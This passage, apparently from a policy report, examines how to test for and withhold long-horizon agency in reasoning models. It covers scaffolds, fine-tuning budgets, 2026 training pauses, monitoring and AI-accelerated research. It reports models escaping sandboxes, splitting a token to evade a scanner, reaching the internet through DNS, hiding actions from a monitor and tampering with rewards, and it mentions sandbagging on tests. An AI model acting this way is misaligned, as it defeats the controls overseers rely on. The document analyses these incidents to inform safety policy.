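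*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) argues that a scaffold can add an ability the model lacks. Its theoretical example is determining whether a route exists between two points in a network. The model only has to check whether a direct link joins two given points, which is trivial. An ordinary program keeps a list of the points it has reached, uses the model to find their neighbours, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of points. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every such problem by itself with only a short chain of thought.

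They then tested whether training could move a scaffold's contribution into the model. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% on competition mathematics when a scaffold called it 85 times and combined the results. After fine-tuning on transcripts of those runs, the same model levelled off at about 36% when answering once. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, as did a longer chain of thought in a simpler arithmetic experiment.

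The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues let the model retry, while Gai and colleagues compared the scaffold with a single answer. Both groups found that a larger model could do what the scaffold did. Testers who rely on fine-tuning alone will miss part of the latent agency, according to Gai and colleagues' result, which is another reason for step 4. Kim and colleagues' result means testers should also record how often the model succeeds at least once in many attempts, since a customer who can check results automatically can keep trying.

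In the network example, the model contributed only correct single steps, and the program supplied the persistence. Keeping agent transcripts out of training does not prevent this, and improving the model's reasoning makes each step more reliable.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Testers and customers no longer have to write scaffolds by hand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Each strong model received 195 labelled examples and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then tested the scaffolds on 3,900 questions, most of them new to the strong model. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds improved its score, to an average of 76%. The best, written by GPT-5.5, raised it to 91%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold.

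These were theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character in a story believes or wants, not agent tasks. Much of the gain came from code that did the reasoning in the model's place. On one of the four benchmarks, the answer depended on whether a character had seen something change, and the best scaffolds scored 100% by applying rules. Such scores reflect the benchmark more than the model. A tester can check for this by putting a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly drops, the code is doing the reasoning and the result provides little evidence about latent agency.

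The same five scaffold writers also raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, by an average of 26 points, compared with 11 for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. If this pattern holds for agent tasks, a good scaffold would help a deliberately weak agent more than an ordinary commercial one.

Someone who can use a strong agent to write scaffolds could often give that agent the whole job. Scaffolding the restricted reasoner is worthwhile only if the reasoner is much better than the agent at some part of the work, such as chemistry or mathematics. The policy is meant to produce that kind of reasoner, so the test should include jobs where scientific judgement is the hard part.

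### What 78 examples achieved

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied how little agent data a model needs. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research jobs until each one succeeded, and the team recorded everything the model wrote, every tool call and every result. The transcripts averaged 42,400 tokens and totaled about 3.3 million, roughly one two-thousandth as many as in the transcripts that Yandex added to its pretraining data. The team fine-tuned two sizes of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-4.5 on the transcripts and tested them on AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks.

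| Model and training data | Average score on AgencyBench |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, no extra training | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 78 examples | 34.3% |
| GLM-4.5, no extra training | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5, 78 examples | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.5, 260 examples from another set | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.5, 7,610 web-search examples | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.5, 10,000 programming examples | 47.8% |

The gains are large for so little data, and they show that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Two of the larger sets made the model worse. But GLM-4.5's developers had already designed it for reasoning, programming and agent work, and reported that 90.6% of its tool calls succeeded. The 78 examples may mainly have taught it how to behave in one scaffold and on one style of project. They raised its score only from 36.8% to 45.6% on a customer-service test and from 33.6% to 36.6% on a data-science test.

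The test also had only ten tasks, and the training jobs resembled them. The paper's example request, a five-part job to build a Gomoku board game, closely matches one of the ten. If that request was among the 78 training jobs, the model had trained on a job very similar to a test task.

LIMI shows that a small amount of data can greatly improve a model that already has agent skill. It doesn't show what the same data would do for a reasoner whose developer kept agent transcripts out of all training. The stronger of the two models gained more, 28 points against 17, which fits Shen and colleagues' chess result that better pretraining makes later training more effective.

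Much heavier training can turn an ordinary pretrained model into an agent. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, not specialised in programming, that solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified after training in a large collection of software environments. That is more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with any scaffold in the survey. Such training goes well beyond light fine-tuning, but it shows that a test result holds only up to the training budget the tester used.

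### Dividing a gain between scaffold and model

Suppose a company's new system scores far better than its old one, and both the model and the scaffold have changed. The company may want to credit the scaffold, since that would mean its model has not become a better agent. An auditor can check this by scoring all four combinations of old and new model with old and new scaffold.

For example, *Satori-SWE* reports that GPT-4o scored 23.0% in SWE-agent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% in Agentless, a gain of 27.8 points. Switching the scaffold from SWE-agent to Agentless first adds 15.8 points, and then switching the model adds 12.0. In the opposite order, the model adds 10.6 points and the scaffold 17.2. On average across the two orders, the scaffold accounts for 16.5 points, or 59% of the gain, and the model for 11.3.

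The table applies the same calculation to two newer comparisons.

| Source | Change of model | Change of scaffold | Total gain | Due to scaffold | Due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Satori-SWE* | GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent to Agentless | 27.8 points | 16.5 (59%) | 11.3 (41%) |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 to Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose to OpenCode | 12 points | 5 (42%) | 7 (58%) |
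| Liu and Han | Qwen3.6-35B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode to Claude Code | 16.8 points | 1.4 (9%) | 15.3 (91%) |

The percentages would be different for other pairs. The older scores may come from different versions of the models, and one task is worth 2 points in Vats and Golev's study. The share due to the scaffold is lowest where both scaffolds are mature products and the models differ most.

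The same calculation works with fine-tuning in place of the scaffold. The score rose by 56.5 points from GLM-4.5-Air without extra training to GLM-4.5 fine-tuned on the 78 examples. The examples added 17.3 points to the small model and 28.4 to the large one. The average, 22.9 points, is 40% of the total rise, and the larger model accounts for the rest. When a gain depends this much on whether the model or the training changes first, the auditor should report both point gains, since no single percentage describes it well.

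### A pass mark

A developer could pass the test by meeting two conditions. First, the best time horizon in any of the four steps stays below the promised limit, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. Second, the testers have stopped making progress, meaning that doubling their effort on scaffolds and data raises the time horizon by less than the usual difference between identical runs.

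The limit has to apply to the final level, not the gain. A model that improves fivefold, from 2 minutes to 10, is still a weak agent, but a much smaller relative gain, from 50 minutes to 70, puts a model over a one-hour limit.

"Cheaply" also needs a number. A reasonable budget for fine-tuning is $10,000, which is 1% of the estimated cost of R1's reinforcement learning. Testers could spend up to a month on scaffolds. The researchers who introduced METR's time horizons spent two to three weeks of engineering time on scaffolds for two of the models they tested, according to Starace, and METR spent less than a week on R1.

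Suppose that a developer has promised a limit of one hour and the testers get these results, which are invented.

| Test | Time horizon | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Best of six scaffolds | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Plain loop after 100 examples | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Best scaffold after 100 examples | 35 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Best scaffold after 1,000 examples | 65 minutes | 100 minutes |

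If 1,000 good examples cost less than $10,000, the model fails, even though it tested at one-fifth of the limit in the plain loop. If they cost more, it meets the first condition but not the second, because its time horizon was still rising when the money ran out. The developer could then claim only that the model resists very small efforts to elicit agency.

The testers should also show that they can find hidden agency. Someone could train a capable agent to stop after a few actions and give it to them without saying what was done. If they can't recover most of its skill within the budget, their failure to find such skill in the reasoner is very weak evidence that it has none.

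Some dangers would escape even a careful test:

- **Later scaffolds.** Nobody can test a scaffold that does not exist yet. Liu and Han cite some mild reassurance, a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought a fixed model no significant gain while nearly doubling its use of tokens. That model probably had agent training, though, and a weak agent may have more left to gain.
- **Falling prices.** If the testers reject a scaffold because it costs $500 a task, a tenfold fall in prices would make it affordable a year later. They should ignore the cost of running the model, or allow at least ten times what a customer would pay today.
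- **Groups of agents.** The test measures one agent at a time. The Hugging Face attackers divided up their work and shared their discoveries, and a time horizon for a single copy would not have predicted what 700 copies did together.
- **Other kinds of work.** A pass on software tasks does not show that the model would be weak at running a laboratory or a marketing campaign, where the best scaffold may look very different.
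- **Deliberate underperformance.** A model that recognises the test might hold back. Fine-tuning on successful runs makes this harder to keep up, but it does not rule it out.
- **Larger budgets.** The 62.4% in *daVinci-Env* came from training far beyond this budget. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with enough money can do the same, and the result of the test then describes only what a small team could achieve.

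## Withholding autonomy in training or in deployment

A developer that finds latent agency in its reasoning model can change the training, or keep the model and limit how people use it. It might end every session after an hour, remove the tools that reach the internet, sell some features only to approved customers, or stop its own staff from running the model unattended. A company that has trained a capable agent on purpose can set the same limits.

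Leaving out agent-specific training keeps a model's long-horizon skill weak wherever it is run, at least until someone fine-tunes it. A deployment limit leaves the skill in the model's parameters and relies on the surrounding software and rules to restrict its use. Developers can also train the skill on computers cut off from the outside world, which reduces accidents during training, but the finished agent still has the skill.

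OpenAI and Anthropic paused or restricted a good deal of work in 2026. They mostly used deployment limits and isolation.

### What the two companies stopped

OpenAI restricted its staff's use of a long-running model before it restricted training. Around May 2026, it announced that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model behaved in limited internal use. One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case,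 a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login token, so the model split the token in two and rebuilt it when the program ran.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and didn't say for how long. It wrote new tests based on these failures and added a monitor that reviews whole runs rather than single actions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that, had it not timed out, would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine.

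OpenAI also found that the model forgot its instructions on long runs, and trained it to remember them. This part of the fix probably made the model safer and also better at long tasks, which is the skill a policy of restraint would withhold.

The next pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its leading models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company replaced the pause with stronger isolation and wider monitoring.

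On September 20, during reinforcement learning, a research model got around its internet block by using DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, OpenAI responded by pausing tool-enabled work on its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents still practise with browsers and code.

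OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted customers' access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions, limiting them to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction applies to cybersecurity rather than autonomy, so customers can still give Astra long tasks in other fields.

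Anthropic acted mainly on training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect models probing or escaping their environments, and adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward models for evading it. In November, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that no incident prompted this delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

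| Measure | Where it acted | Duration | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause on staff use of its long-running model | Internal use | Not disclosed | Ended several weeks before July 20, with limited access |
| OpenAI's August pause | Training | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on August 28 | Ended, though OpenAI was still holding back some small runs on September 1 |
| OpenAI's September halt to tool use | Training, evaluation and internal use | 11 days | Ended on October 1; the ban on live internet in training was still in force on November 18 |
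| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | Customer access | No end date | Open-ended, with wider access planned for defenders |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments | Training | Several weeks | Mostly ended by August 31; no date given for the rest |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Training of the next model | At least six weeks | Still in force |

None of these measures is a policy of permanent restraint. In each pause, the company stopped work, installed certain safeguards, and resumed the same kind of work once it judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI built its stored copy of the web so that agents could keep learning to browse. Anthropic's pause of training environments came closest to withholding a skill, but Anthropic chose the environments by risk, not task length, and brought most of them back.

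### Stolen or published parameters

Deployment limits do nothing once someone else has the model's parameters. A one-hour session limit, for example, runs on the developer's servers, and a thief will run the model on other servers. If autonomy was withheld in training, the thief gets a weak agent and has to pay for agent training. For a model that passed the test for latent agency, this would cost more than the testers' budget. That expense might deter a criminal group but would not deter a government.

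A developer that keeps its parameters private can reduce this risk through security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder. A developer that publishes its parameters can withhold autonomy only in training.

### Misuse by customers

Deployment limits work better than training limits against misuse by customers. The developer can allow a function for a hospital's security team, refuse it to an anonymous account, and change either decision within hours. Withholding autonomy in training denies it to both. A criminal could also still ask a model that reasons well but is weak as an agent for dangerous knowledge, so the model would still need refusals and account checks.

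These checks are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty different prompts would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83). Classifiers and account monitoring could still stop that request.

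Limits on session length are easier to get around, because a customer can save the agent's files and notes when a session ends and load them into a new one. The developer would notice only by linking the sessions. OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations to catch cyber abuse by high-risk users, and developers could use the same approach to enforce a limit on the total length of a project.

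### The developer's own agents

A model used inside the company that developed it often has much more access than a customer's copy. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November safety policy, mentions wider internet access, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company also has to enforce the limits on its own staff, who gain the most from relaxing them.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it had switched them off for the evaluation, as testers often do to see everything a model can do. Anthropic likewise gives cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners versions with weaker safeguards, and its July incidents involved such versions. A company that relies on deployment limits will therefore keep some copies of its agent without them.

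Monitoring can fill part of the gap, but it has had flaws. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Testing before release is not a substitute either. After its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

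A company with only weak agents would have much less to monitor, provided that its staff did not use another company's agents instead. It would also give up a useful tool for testing its own security. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how OpenAI used its own agents to attack its training environments. Some services in those environments still had outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services.

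### Harm during training

Limiting autonomy only at deployment would not stop a model from escaping during training, as an OpenAI model did in September. Leaving long tasks with tools out of training would remove most of the opportunity to escape. Isolation also helps, though OpenAI's agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet when the company asked them to test its defences.

Anthropic's research suggests a narrower remedy, which is to repair faulty training environments and continue training agents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where cheating could earn the reward. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This comparison,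 of a kind that was missing after the Hugging Face incident, shows that faulty environments can cause such behaviour. The research did not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of long tasks, so repairing the environments might provide much of the benefit.

Repairing faulty training environments has proved difficult. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as cheating and broken tasks. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Environments with many steps and tools probably offer more ways to cheat than a proof with an automatic checker, which is a reason to leave out the long environments first.

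### A change of mind by management

Managers can lift a deployment limit in an afternoon, because the model already has the skill. OpenAI went further with the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. It says it deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers (OpenAI, 2026). But anyone who controls the key can restore the model with all its abilities.

A company that withheld autonomy in training would have to build or buy environments and run new reinforcement learning to add it later, which would probably take weeks. Judging by R1, the cost would not be much of an obstacle. The delay matters more because it gives directors, staff and any outside auditor time to notice and object.

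Developers can go back on written promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The speed and cost of stopping

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI had by November. The software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before producing any output, so refusing permission stops the job. The delay is at most 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from OpenAI's frontier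 research.

Detection and judgement take longer than 35 seconds. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. The total is an hour, the same time the model in the GitHub case took to find a hole in its sandbox. Control Room shortens this because the monitor can now order a stop itself.

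Stopping a run doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

These measures also took computing and staff time. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as generating the model output it monitored. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". During its security drive in the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

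Yet Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important training for a week or two and recover. They are weak evidence of how much a company would lose by doing without agents for years, since most of the money and effort went into making agents safe enough to continue with.

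### Choosing and verifying a measure

Outsiders found out about most of these pauses only after the companies had begun or finished them. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the delayed pretraining or will see the day it begins. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk.

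The table compares the measures by the threats they address. The reversal times are estimates.

| Measure | Suits | Weak against | Time to reverse | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave long agent tasks out of training | Theft, publication, internal agents, harm during training | Misuse of the model's knowledge; anyone with a large training budget | Weeks | Auditors with the training records, and testers with access to the model |
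| Train agents without internet access | Harm during training | Every threat after training | Hours | Auditors inside the company |
| Limit and monitor staff use | Internal agents | Theft; managers who exempt a project | Hours | Auditors inside the company |
| Limit customers' tools and session length | Careless use by customers | Theft; internal agents; customers who link sessions | Minutes | Any customer |
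| Reserve functions for approved users | Deliberate misuse by customers | Theft; internal agents | Minutes | Customers can test the refusals; only the developer knows who has access |
| Encrypt and withdraw a finished model | Internal agents, misuse by customers | A change of mind; theft of the key | Hours | Auditors inside the company |
| Delay the next training run | Gaining time to fix security | Every threat once the delay ends | Immediate | Auditors who saw the original schedule |

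A company that wants lasting restraint should start with the first row and add limits on customers, which training alone cannot replace. It should also withdraw any capable agent it already has, because its staff could otherwise keep using it. The company could make a reversal visible by agreeing to report every new training environment to an outside auditor before using it.

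## How far a non-autonomous reasoner could speed up AI research

One reason to withhold long-horizon autonomy is to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. But a company that followed the policy would still have an excellent reasoner, and its staff could ask it about AI research all day. They might use it to design the next reasoner, or the agent-specific training that the policy leaves out.

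*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that people often conflate. AI research becomes automatable when AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when better AI is enough to speed up progress without more researchers or computing power. In an intelligence explosion, capability goes to infinity in finite time. A model that needs a person to run every experiment can't fully automate research, but it could still make research much faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that AI research might accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it.

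### Which steps need autonomy

OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The table covers the first five. Its division of labour is a judgement based on what self-contained answers can include.

| Step | What a model that only answers questions can do | What it leaves to people or other software |
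|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Rank projects, or suggest the next step from a record of the work so far | Keeping the record and committing the money |
| Ideas and designs | Propose hypotheses, model designs and experiment plans | Very little |
| Code | Write a short program in one reply | Fitting it into a large codebase, running the tests and repairing what breaks |
| Running experiments | Write the launch script and explain an error message | Watching runs for days and restarting them after a crash |
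| Reading results | Interpret the tables and logs it receives | Running the follow-up analyses |

Running experiments is the part of AI research that depends most on long-horizon autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic about its own research, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days the company would normally expect. A reasoner without tools might have suggested the same tests, but the engineer would have had to run each one and paste in the result.

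A model can do some of the work of choosing research directions in a single answer, even though this seems like the most autonomous part of research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

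A non-autonomous reasoner could take the same test. But the 64% is less useful than it looks because the company picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A team that always followed the model would lose more good decisions than it gained unless its own judgement was usually poor.

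OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share may understate how much models contribute to planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

### The bottleneck formula

How much faster a whole research project goes depends on the parts that the model does not help with:

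speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a model makes a share f of the work s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1/((1 − f) + f/s), where f is measured by the time the work would take without AI. Gwern applied this law to human approval. With s = 10, the project becomes about 1.4 times as fast if the model helps with 30% of the work, and about 2.2 times as fast if it helps with 60%. Even if the model did its part instantly, these figures would rise only to 1.43 and 2.5.

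The formula leaves out the time people spend passing work to and from the model. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI and the model can do 60 hours of that work ten times as fast. The project then takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours. If the researcher has to paste in a result and write a new question 120 times, at five minutes each, that adds ten hours, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. An agent that needed instructions only six times would add half an hour.

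So an agent that helped with the same work as the reasoner would be only about 20% faster overall. The larger gain would come from work the reasoner cannot do. If the agent also ran and repaired the experiments, raising f from 0.6 to 0.9, the project would take 10 + 9 + 0.5 = 19.5 hours, a speed-up of 5.1.

One person can also supervise several agents at once. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. A researcher who has to answer a model every few minutes can't do much else. The formula describes one project at a time, so it leaves out this difference and understates what autonomy adds.

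It also overstates what either kind of model adds, because research needs computers as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies hire researchers and buy computing in sensible proportions, 1% more research labour produces about a third of 1% more research. If that third stays constant, making every researcher four times as productive would then multiply research output by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

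### What the companies report about themselves

Most measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that do the research. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Anthropic's records | Shows who wrote the code, not how useful it was |
| Engineers merged 8 times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic's records | Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates productivity |
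| Staff produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI | Median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Guesses, which Anthropic thinks were somewhat high |
| Claude made a small training program about 52 times as fast, up from 3 times a year earlier | Anthropic's standard test for new models | Depends on how slow the starting program was |
| Agents worked 3.1 days for each human workday | OpenAI's records, August 2026 | Counts running time, whatever the result |
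| Over half of successful tasks of 4–8 hours needed human help | An automatic classifier at OpenAI, covering six months of 2026 | One correction counts the same as twenty |

Lines merged per engineer, the measure behind the eightfold figure, stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although late in that period staff had chatbots and could copy code from them. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models worked alone for longer. That pattern fits the view that a model that only answers questions does little to raise engineering output.

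But the models also became much better reasoners over those years. The chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than the reasoner the policy is meant to produce, and nobody has measured how much a 2026 model would help engineers who could only copy and paste. Counting lines of code also favours agents, which can produce a great deal of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

OpenAI's figure on human help shows that agents still needed supervision in the summer of 2026, but nearly half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed no intervention, and a reasoner without autonomy could not have done any of those. OpenAI describes its current system as an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The policy would rule out both this intern and OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as a system that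 could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less supervision.

The staff poll needs the most caution. METR notes in its review that its research has found it hard to get calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. The formula can reconcile this with the poll. If staff were four times as fast on the work that AI helped with, research as a whole would be twice as fast only if that work made up two-thirds of the total. The staff may also have overestimated their speedup.

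### Programs that supply the persistence

A company can get some of the benefit of an agent without training one, by writing an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a reasoner for the next idea. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, works like the search loop described earlier, with fixed code scoring the model's proposals. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster matrix multiplication and with improvements to chip circuits that went into production. Both are useful for AI, which runs on matrix multiplication and specialised chips.

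How much such a loop speeds up training depends on how much of the run's time the improved piece takes up. If the piece takes 5% of the run and becomes 25% faster, the run gets 1% shorter. That saving would be worthwhile for a large company, but it would take many like it to change the pace of progress.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, applied the same idea to the scaffold around a model. The model's parameters never change, and the loop has four steps:

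1. A program runs the model on a set of tasks, and a checker marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
2. The program groups the failures by cause, such as a missing output file that resulted from the model exploring for too long.
3. The same model reads this summary and proposes several small, different changes to its own scaffold.
4. The program tests each change on the original tasks and on a second set whose transcripts the model never sees. It keeps a change that lowers neither score and raises at least one, then starts again.

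On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5 and from 23.8% to 38.1% for a smaller Qwen model. These figures probably overstate the gains a little, because the program used the second set's scores to decide which changes to keep, so it would have kept changes that did well by luck.

For a developer withholding autonomy, what the scaffold fixed matters more than the size of the gain. The Qwen model's new scaffold stopped it from repeating failed commands and exploring endlessly, and reminded it to produce the required files after an error. METR found that R1 also had trouble recovering from mistakes. A reasoner could therefore help write the code that makes up for its own weakness as an agent. However, the models in this experiment still acted as agents on the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 had been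 trained for such work. Nobody has run the loop with a reasoner whose developer deliberately withheld agent skills.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) also lets the loop retrain the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of attempts at a task by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. It then either rewrites that model's scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning, choosing the training method itself. The retraining adjusts a small set of parameters added to the model.

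One task was to choose the right criminal charge, out of 191, for a Chinese court case. Scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, above the previous record of 45.0%, mainly by having the model write a conventional text classifier. Retraining then raised accuracy to 70.1%, but that further gain is weak evidence because the scripts that earned rewards during retraining ran on the test cases. On a task from AlphaEvolve's benchmark involving a calculation used to predict protein structures, the loop cut the running time from the previous best of 1,161 microseconds to 1,017.

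SIA would be harder to audit than a plain search loop. Claude needs to plan at most one round in each call, since ordinary code keeps the records and decides when to stop. But those records include everything the other model did, so Claude can carry out a strategy over many rounds. The loop can also perform the agent-specific training that the policy is meant to prevent.

A company could allow loops that edit code and forbid loops that change a model's parameters. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the scaffold, the software around a model, as typically faster and easier to reverse than updates to the model itself. An auditor can also read the difference between two versions of a scaffold, but not between two sets of parameters.

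All these loops need a person to define the task and a checker that can score results using few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in finding a better model design. They therefore predict growth spurts. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on a process that a loop can improve and half on one that it cannot. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that process further cannot make the run more than twice as efficient. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

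Agents may be less limited to tasks with a score, though the best example had one too. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Because each idea could be scored, a fixed loop around a reasoner might have done much of this work, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

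### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even a large speed-up can fade if each new model adds less to research than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

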